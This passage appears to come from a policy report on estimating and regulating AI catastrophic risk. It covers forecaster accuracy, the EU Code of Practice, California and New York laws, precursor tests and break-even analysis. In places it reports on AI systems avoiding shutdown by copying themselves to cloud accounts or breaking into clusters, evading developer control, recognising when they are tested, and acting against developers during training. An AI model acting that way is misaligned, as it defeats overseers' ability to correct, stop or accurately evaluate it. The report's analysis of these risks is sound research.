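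Todd scored a set of forecasts that included Todd's own, and chose which ones to discuss. All of them cover the same 18 months, when progress was unusually fast. Someone who always predicts rapid progress would look very good in such a period and bad in a slow one. That objection applies less to the tournament, whose participants made their forecasts before ChatGPT's release and also expected slower progress than occurred.

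### Test scores and practical effects

The results suggest that forecasters underestimate how well AI will do on tests and overestimate what it will change in practice. The main cases don't all fit:

| Outcome | Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | It happened | Too low |
| AI matches the top virologists on a test | After 2030 | April 2025 | Too slow |
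| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 | Too low |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% | Too low |
| Yearly rate of revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | Too low |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by late 2026 | None expected | None seen | About right |
| Novices who complete the laboratory tasks with AI | 27% | 5.2% | Too high |

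There is fairly strong evidence that forecasters have underestimated AI test scores. Different groups made predictions in different years about mathematics, programming and biology, and nearly all predicted scores that were too low. But the errors share a cause, rapid progress in AI, so they don't show how accurate forecasters would be if progress stalled.

The table contains one clear overestimate of AI's practical effects, and it comes from one trial with nine successes in total. Forecasters underestimated other practical effects, namely how much people would pay for AI and use it at work. The climate forecasts were too optimistic, but they concern another technology. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects of treatments in social science experiments. If that tendency applied here, the forecasters might have made the same mistake about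 any new teaching aid, and we can learn little about AI in particular from their error.

The evidence better fits a narrower claim, that forecasters may expect AI to master tasks on a computer later than it does, and may be too quick to assume that it will help an untrained person do something difficult by hand. The best support comes from biological studies in the same field and year. Models matched expert virologists on a test about five years earlier than forecast, and a few months later gave novices much less help than expected. But this is a single pair of results, and the claim was fitted to them afterwards.

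If evaluators often underestimate the chance that a capability will arrive and overestimate the harm it would cause, the two errors partly cancel in their estimates of expected harm. Suppose an evaluator gives a 20% chance to a capability that is certain to arrive by a given date, and overestimates the resulting harm by a factor of three. The first error divides the estimate of expected harm by five and the second multiplies it by three, leaving it 40% too low. Correcting only the more publicized error could make the estimate less accurate.

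### Whether evidence brings forecasters together

Participants in the tournament had months to debate and could earn money by persuading others, yet few changed their minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue that people weighing the evidence carefully should have moved towards each other. They suggest that participants instead looked for evidence that confirmed their views, particularly on questions about the distant future, where they could not soon be proved wrong. Consistent with this, the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

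Some participants gave a simpler explanation in comments on the institute's announcement. They recalled being tired by the time the two sides met, debating in slow written threads, and not having to reply. A reader pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

A second project tested whether better conditions would narrow the disagreement. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran what it called an adversarial collaboration between 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They read, wrote and talked by video for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, they could summarise each other's arguments well. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe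 by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, not because of the discussion.

Fatigue and poor communication therefore can't be the whole explanation. The two groups started from different assumptions about how quickly the world changes and how far to trust arguments with many steps. They were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause severe harm, including large falls in population or well-being, over the next thousand years. The sceptics put the probability at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. Much of the dispute is about when AI might cause harm and how severe that harm might be.

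The participants also searched for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could survive and operate on their own, including by avoiding attempts to shut them down. The institute calculated that the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

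That number is low partly because, if your probabilities are consistent, your estimate after hearing an answer must on average equal your estimate now. So the two sides can expect the gap between them to shrink only if they disagree about how likely each answer is.

Suppose a pessimist puts the risk at 20% and sees a 60% chance that a warning sign will appear. The pessimist would raise the estimate to 24% if it appeared and lower it to 14% if it didn't. A sceptic puts the risk at 0.12%, sees a 10% chance of the sign, and would move to 0.75% if it appeared and 0.05% if it didn't. If the sign doesn't appear, the gap between them falls from about 20 points to 14. If it does appear, the gap grows to about 23 points, even though the sceptic's estimate has risen sixfold. A good crux can therefore show that one side was wrong about the near future without bringing the two sides' estimates of the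 distant future closer.

More encouragingly, forecasters' estimates of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 moved into a notably narrower range after the laboratory trial. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts and answered again. The middle half of the original estimates had run from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. In the second survey, 26 people lowered their estimate, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

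This question was about a date three years away, and the forecasters had new data on a specific disagreement about how much a novice can do in a laboratory. The tournament gave people mostly arguments about the end of the century. The new data may explain why these forecasters converged when the tournament's participants didn't, but they also saw one another's answers, and the 12 who didn't return may have held unusual views. The forecasters' agreement also doesn't show that they were right, since nobody knows whether 0.2% is closer to the truth than 0.3%.

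### What would settle these questions

Many of the tournament's and the collaboration's remaining questions come due in 2030, and some will be more informative than others. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to one (0.99 to 0.91).

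A sign has to be worded clearly enough for both sides to agree on whether it has appeared. A reader of the collaboration's report asked what "avoiding being deactivated" meant in the crux about independent AI systems. It could mean opening accounts with several cloud companies and starting new copies, or breaking into secure computing clusters, which is much harder. If an AI system does only the first, the two sides may disagree about whether that counts.

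The most useful single test would be to repeat the laboratory trial with current models, but with many more participants or easier tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to the 11% that forecasters expect by 2030, the trial would need about 650 people in each group. The original size would be enough to detect a fivefold uplift, from 5% to 25%. The forecasters said that such an uplift would raise their median estimate of the outbreak risk from 0.2% to 0.7%. If a trial finds that uplift and their estimates don't rise, forecasters will again have abandoned a conditional forecast after its condition was met.

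To find out whether forecasters overestimate practical effects, researchers would need to collect predictions of both a model's test score and its effect on people's work, for the same skill at the same time. Five independent studies that all found overestimates would be fairly convincing, because chance alone would produce that result only about 3% of the time. The studies should cover office work as well as laboratory work, since the forecasts of revenue and everyday use were too low.

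Researchers could settle the question about convergence more easily by showing some forecasters only the result of a new trial, some only the group's forecasts, and some both. If estimates move closer together among those who saw only the result, the evidence is causing the convergence.

None of this would directly test anyone's estimate for 2100. The institute leaves open how much a good record up to 2030 should count, and theories with similar predictions for the next few years can still differ about the rest of the century. If the people who forecast 2030 best share a view of the long-run risk, that would be the first evidence of a link between accuracy and views of that risk, which the 38 answers so far have not shown.

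## What a regulator or evaluator needs from an estimate

Jackson and colleagues point out that the same risk model can be good enough for one purpose and inadequate for another. Nobody knows yet whose estimates of AI risk for 2100 deserve trust, but officials can make some decisions well even with an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten. Other decisions, such as declaring an AI model safe, need better evidence than anyone has.

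### Four uses of an estimate

An evaluator needs only orders of magnitude to rank risks. Suppose an evaluator expects AI-assisted fraud to cost $5 billion a year and AI-assisted theft of industrial designs to cost $20 million, and either figure could be ten times too high or too low. Even if the fraud estimate is ten times too high and the theft estimate ten times too low, fraud costs $500 million and theft $200 million, so fraud still ranks first. When two estimates can each be wrong by a factor of ten, their order is certain only if one is more than a hundred times the other.

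An official choosing between safeguards needs to rank them, and the ranking can be right even if the estimate of the danger is wrong. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 safeguards without asking how likely the harms were. Depending on the kind of harm, 70% to 91% agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would reduce the risk, and 62% to 87% said the same of independent audits before release. These percentages show how many experts thought a safeguard would work, not how much harm it would prevent per dollar. The experts also had to assume that competent regulators would oversee each safeguard, and fewer than 8% of the experts worked in industry. An official deciding whether to buy any safeguard at all also needs to know whether the risk is above the break-even probability.

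Setting a limit on risk partly means deciding how much danger people should have to accept, which forecasting can't settle. Enforcing the limit requires an estimate of the risk, and the closer the risk is to the limit, the more accurate the estimate must be. If the limit is 1% a year, a crude model is enough to show whether a risk of 0.001% or 40% exceeds it, but not a risk of 0.8%. Jackson and colleagues suggest that regulators who set or enforce limits may need cautious assumptions and upper-bound estimates, while people choosing what to work on first can manage with lower bounds.

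Certifying that a model is safe requires an upper bound on the total risk, including the risk of harms nobody has thought of. A clean record can't supply one in any reasonable time. By the rule of three, it would take 3,000 years without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that the annual risk is below 0.1%.

### Why selected scenarios give a lower bound

Analysts can model only some of the ways AI could cause harm, so the total expected harm is at least as large as the expected harm in the scenarios they model. SaferAI, for example, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. If nine such models gave a total of $500 million a year, the true figure would be $1 billion if they covered half the expected harm, and $5 billion if they covered a tenth. Jackson and colleagues say that nobody has an objective test for whether a set of scenarios is complete enough, even in cybersecurity, where analysts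 have long-established lists of attack methods.

The total can still be too high if the estimates for the selected scenarios are too high, as SaferAI's ransomware estimates may be. It can also be too high if the same attackers appear in more than one scenario. A gang that spends the year on ransomware has less time for fraud, so adding two separately calculated losses may count the same gang twice.

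*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a similar limitation in tests of a model's capabilities. A success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure may only mean that the testers used the model badly. In one set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of software flaws of a certain type. When other researchers gave it better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

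A regulator can use a lower bound to refuse a release, because if the risk from the nine modelled attacks alone exceeds a limit on total risk, the total does too. If the risk from those attacks is below the limit, the regulator has learned little about whether the model is safe. Regulators therefore need different evidence to certify a model than to reject one.

### What the rules require

The European Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing the Code or by other means. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

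The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code on severe risks, requires developers of the most advanced models to write scenarios for each such risk, model them with methods that are at least "state-of-the-art", and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. Jackson and colleagues say there is no consensus on what the state of the art is. A developer may give the estimate as a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros, or may just call the probability "unlikely" and the impact "high".

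The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, usually by sorting models into tiers according to what they can do. The tiers must be measurable, and they must include at least one that the model hasn't reached. Developers may add estimates of risk to the definition of a tier but don't have to. They must also leave a safety margin, which has to allow for several things that could go wrong:

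- the model may become more capable after the assessment
- the tests may have failed to bring out what it can do
- similar assessments may have been inaccurate in the past
- people may find ways around the safeguards

If the risk isn't acceptable, the developer may not proceed until it is.

The Code also covers capabilities that no one has observed. For each risk with tiers, developers must estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can use surveys and forecasts made jointly with other companies, but they must explain their assumptions. Since forecasters' predicted dates for the virology test were years too late, a developer who relies on such surveys should probably make the early end of the range earlier.

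American states have written shorter rules. California's SB 53, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of these:

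- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- the model carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as theft or murder, without meaningful human oversight
- the model evades the control of its developer or user

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework describing how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk. They must summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

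New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition as California's law and very similar duties, after an amendment in March 2026 brought it closer to that law. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each point, and must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Under New York's law, a fall in share value doesn't count as property damage. California's law took effect in January 2026, New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and an Illinois law also starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

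The California and New York laws are precise about severity but give no probability at which a risk becomes "material". One developer could ignore any risk below 1% a year while another worries about 1 in 100,000, and both could argue that they were following the law. New York can fine developers up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations, if they don't follow their own frameworks. This gives developers a reason to leave numbers out of their frameworks, because the state can more easily prove that a developer exceeded a limit of 0.1% than that it failed to keep the risk "low".

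### Limits on capability and limits on risk

The Code and the two state laws rely mainly on capability thresholds, which a developer can test for before releasing an AI model and an outside evaluator can check by repeating the test. A limit on risk is closer to what people care about, but a regulator can check it only with a risk model that depends on many judgements. Touzet and colleagues nevertheless suggest that developers could model the risks, independent experts could audit the results, and regulators could compare them with limits set in advance.

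Capability thresholds can group together models that pose very different risks. Suppose two companies have models with the same score on a hacking test. One company gives access to 500 vetted security firms, while the other lets anyone download its model. A capability threshold would put both models in the same tier, whereas a limit on risk would distinguish between them because the second is available to many more criminals.

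A regulator can combine the two approaches by using a risk model to choose the capability threshold. Suppose the regulator wants to keep the annual chance of some disaster below 0.1%. A risk model, with numbers invented for this example, gives these results:

| Score on a hacking test | Annual risk | Annual risk if the estimates are three times too low |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.02% | 0.06% |
| 60% | 0.08% | 0.24% |
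| 80% | 0.3% | 0.9% |

If the risk rises by a constant percentage per point between these scores, it reaches 0.1% at a score of about 63%. If the true risk is three times the estimate, it reaches 0.1% at about 47%. A regulator who considers a threefold error plausible could set the threshold at 47%, which leaves a safety margin of 16 points. Developers would have a clear rule, and the regulator could move the threshold as the risk model improved.

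Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against the worst events. Engineers can sometimes prove from a machine's design that a particular failure is impossible. Nobody can yet do that for the largest AI models, because their developers don't fully understand how the models work. Capability thresholds depend on tests that can miss what a model can do, so they don't provide a firm guarantee either.

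### Testing for an easier ability first

If developers wait to add safeguards until a model has a dangerous capability, it may be too late. Many therefore plan to test for a precursor, an easier ability that should appear first. For example, a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write software with a well-hidden back door. Evaluators work out how future models could cause harm, choose a precursor, and design tasks that measure it. If a model succeeds at those tasks, the developer stops until the safeguards are ready.

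*Declare and Justify* lists seven assumptions behind this plan:

1. Evaluators have considered every important way the next models could cause harm.
2. The test tasks are a good measure of the precursor.
3. A model can't gain the dangerous capability without having the precursor.
4. The testers bring out the model's full ability at the precursor.
5. The precursor appears early enough for someone to notice it before the dangerous capability arrives.
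6. Someone keeps track of everything that makes models more capable, including better data and training methods as well as more computing power.
7. Evaluators can turn the test results into accurate forecasts.

The plan can fail if evaluators test too rarely. Suppose the precursor appears when a developer has used 10 units of computing power to train a model, and the dangerous capability appears at 30. A developer who tests at 8, 16 and 32 units will find the precursor at 16 and can stop. One who tests only at 8 and 32 will find nothing at 8 and both capabilities at 32. To be sure of a warning, evaluators have to keep the increase in computing power between tests smaller than the gap between the two capabilities, which is threefold in this example. Nobody knows how to measure that gap in advance.

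Sometimes evaluators will get no warning, however often they test. Barnett and Thiergart describe a case in which one advance, such as a new training method, produces the precursor and the dangerous capability together. A better way of using an existing model could do the same without more training. A model might also acquire the dangerous capability in a way that doesn't require the precursor.

If the danger is misuse, thorough testing before release can still catch a dangerous capability that appeared without warning. If the danger is a model acting against its developer, testing at that point may be too late, because the harm could occur during training or while the company is using the model internally. This is a good reason for the state laws to cover internal use.

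*Declare and Justify* proposed that developers should have to publish and justify their assumptions, and stop if they couldn't. The rules of 2026 are weaker. The EU Code doesn't require developers to justify all seven assumptions. It does require them to run quick tests at set points during development, such as after a certain amount of training or before giving more people access. They must also explain the assumptions behind their forecasts of when they will reach the next tier, and state the conditions under which their case for a model's safety would no longer hold.

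Tests have become harder to rely on in some ways. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop worried that many models now score near the maximum on standard tests, that models may recognise when someone is testing them, and that developers may not report everything they find. They welcomed a move towards more realistic, open-ended tests, such as the simulated computer networks that the UK AI Security Institute uses to test models' hacking skills. Better tests make the second and fourth assumptions more plausible but don't show that the precursor will come first.

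The seventh assumption is that forecasts are accurate. In 2024 there was almost no track record to check this against. The record that now exists shows that forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI test scores would rise, so evaluators should test more often than those forecasts imply.

### One decision, several methods

This example shows how the methods work together. A country is considering a safeguard against AI-enabled cyberattacks that cause more than $1 billion in damage. All the inputs are invented, so the results aren't estimates of the real risk.

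Five experts put the annual chance of such an attack at 2%, 4%, 6%, 12% and 35%. Officials also look at two reference classes. The first is the country's own history, which includes two cyberattacks of this size in 25 years, with or without AI. Laplace's rule gives 3/27, or 11.1%, for next year, and the officials halve this to 5.6% because they expect AI to play an important part in half of such attacks. The second is 12 similar countries over the past three years. None of them had an AI-enabled attack of this size in those 36 country-years, so Laplace's rule gives 1/38, or 2.6%.

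The safeguard costs $8 million a year and would stop half of these attacks. If the officials count each attack as exactly $1 billion, the smallest loss that qualifies, the break-even probability is:

$8 million / (0.5 × $1 billion) = 1.6%

| Source of the estimate | Annual probability | Above 1.6%? |
|---|---|---|
| Panel, median | 6% | Yes |
| Panel, geometric mean of odds | 7.7% | Yes |
| Panel, arithmetic mean | 11.8% | Yes |
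| Panel, lowest and highest answers | 2% to 35% | Yes |
| Large cyberattacks in this country | 5.6% | Yes |
| AI-enabled attacks in similar countries | 2.6% | Yes |

The officials then check the decision in three scenarios. They allow for the possibility that a safeguard will work less well against more capable attackers.

| Scenario | Annual chance of an attack | Share of attacks stopped | Expected cost without the safeguard | Expected cost with it |
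|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders benefit most from AI | 1% | 60% | $10 million | $12 million |
| Neither side gains an advantage | 6% | 50% | $60 million | $38 million |
| Attackers benefit most from AI | 25% | 30% | $250 million | $183 million |

Buying the safeguard is a mistake only if defenders benefit most, and then it wastes $2 million. If neither side gains an advantage, buying it saves $22 million. Even if the officials ruled out the worst scenario, they would have to be about 92% sure that defenders will benefit most to justify not buying it. The panel, the reference classes and the scenarios therefore all support buying the safeguard, although the probabilities range from 1% to 35%.

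The same estimates don't settle every decision. Suppose the country could pay another $20 million a year for a version that stops 80% of attacks instead of 50%. The officials should compare the extra cost with the extra benefit, which gives a break-even probability of $20 million / (0.3 × $1 billion), or 6.7%. The estimates from both reference classes and the panel's median are below that, but the panel's two other averages are above it.

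A larger panel might not help much, but a better estimate of the damage could. If the average attack of this kind costs $3 billion instead of $1 billion, the break-even probability for the better version falls to 2.2%. Every estimate except the panel's lowest answer is then high enough to justify the extra cost.

None of this evidence would let the officials certify that the annual risk is below 1%. By the rule of three, even the clean record of the 12 similar countries is compatible with a risk of about 8%. The panel's answers also don't show whether any developer's model poses a "catastrophic risk" under California's definition. If a criminal gang closely directs the AI throughout a cyberattack, the attack doesn't meet the definition's condition that the model acted without meaningful human oversight, however much damage it does. To estimate the risk California defines, an evaluator would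 have to ask the experts a narrower question.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it needs | What it gives | How it fails | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | People with relevant knowledge, and questions about observable quantities | A range of probabilities with reasons | Experts share a mistake, or the rule for combining answers determines the result | There are few precedents, and different people know different parts of the answer |
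| Base rates | A record of similar cases | A starting probability and a check on the panel | The choice of cases determines the result, or conditions have changed | At least part of the problem has a record |
| Break-even analysis | The cost and effect of a safeguard, and the size of the loss | The probability above which the safeguard is worth buying | The loss has no clear limit, or plausible estimates fall on both sides | There is a particular decision to make |
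| Scenarios | Several plausible futures and a list of options | The conditions under which each plan fails | The set leaves out what actually happens, or a vivid story seems too likely | People disagree about how the harm would occur |
| Belief and Plausibility | Judgements of the evidence for and against a claim | A measure of how much is unknown | Experts disagree strongly, or officials treat ignorance as danger | Officials are deciding what to investigate |
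| Precursor tests | An easier ability that must come first, and frequent tests | Time to prepare | Both abilities appear together, or the tests miss the first | A developer is training more capable models |

Break-even analysis is often a good place to start because it needs little information and can show that the other methods are unnecessary. If they are still needed, the evaluator at least knows what a panel has to decide.

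### Checking an estimate without waiting for the disaster

Nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe against real events, as insurers check flood models against later floods, and waiting for the catastrophe would defeat the model's purpose. Even for ordinary cyberattacks, Jackson and colleagues report that sources disagree widely about the damage, and that databases of software flaws don't usually record whether an attacker used AI. As more attackers use AI, it will also become harder to find out how they would have performed without it, so researchers may be able to measure uplift only through trials.

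Sensitivity analysis shows which errors would change a decision. In the $8 million safeguard example, raising the highest expert's answer from 35% to 70% raises the panel's arithmetic mean from 11.8% to 18.8%, but the officials would buy the safeguard either way. But if the safeguard stops only a quarter of attacks, the break-even probability rises to 3.2%, which is higher than the 2.6% estimate from similar countries.

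Analysts should also change several inputs at once, because changing them one at a time can miss combinations that would reverse the decision. If the safeguard costs twice as much as expected, the break-even probability is again 3.2%, well below the panel's median of 6%. But if it also stops only a quarter of attacks, the break-even probability rises to 6.4%, and the median no longer supports buying the safeguard.

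Researchers can test parts of a risk model even if they can't test the whole. Suppose a model assumes that with AI, 30% of novice hackers can break into a certain kind of system, and a randomised trial finds that only 15% can. If the model multiplies that probability by the others, its estimate of the risk from novices should be halved. Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing the trial with the model's prediction before updating the model with the new data, because a trial can't test a model already adjusted to fit it. A successful prediction would support only that part of the model, not its assumptions about how many people will try or how much damage they will do.

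A model that was right when it was built can also go out of date. Workshop participants wanted analysts to keep a list of each model's assumptions and the evidence for them, so that they can see which assumptions a new event contradicts. Most thought analysts should update a model not only on fixed dates but also when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI or a new kind of attack. Under the EU Code, developers must reassess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months after a release, or sooner if they have reason to think a framework no longer works.

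Jackson and colleagues also favour using several risk models side by side. Part of the reason is that different questions need different models. A regulator enforcing a limit needs a model that is clear about whether a developer has crossed it, while someone choosing safeguards needs one that shows how each safeguard would interrupt an attack. Comparing models of the same risk can also show which conclusions depend on a particular assumption. Suppose two models estimate how much damage three safeguards would prevent each year:

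| Safeguard | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| A | $50 million | $400 million |
| B | $20 million | $150 million |
| C | $5 million | $30 million |

The models' estimates differ by a factor of six to eight, but A prevents the most damage and C the least in every model. If the three cost the same, an official who can afford only one should choose A. If A costs $100 million a year, whether it is worth buying depends on which model's estimate the official uses, and the official has to find out why the estimates are so far apart.

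Weather forecasters average their models, giving more weight to those with better records. This has produced well-calibrated forecasts with narrower ranges. Analysts of AI catastrophes can average their models too, but they have no record of outcomes on which to base the weights. Agreement among models or among experts is also weak evidence if they share a mistaken assumption.

Models from independent teams are less likely to share such mistakes. Some workshop participants thought developers should build the basic risk models and outside evaluators should challenge them with their own information. Participants also warned that an organisation shouldn't audit a developer to which it has sold services. They considered an international body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which combines the results of many independent models. But governments that preferred low estimates have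 pressured that panel, and AI companies would have a similar reason to push for low estimates of AI risk.
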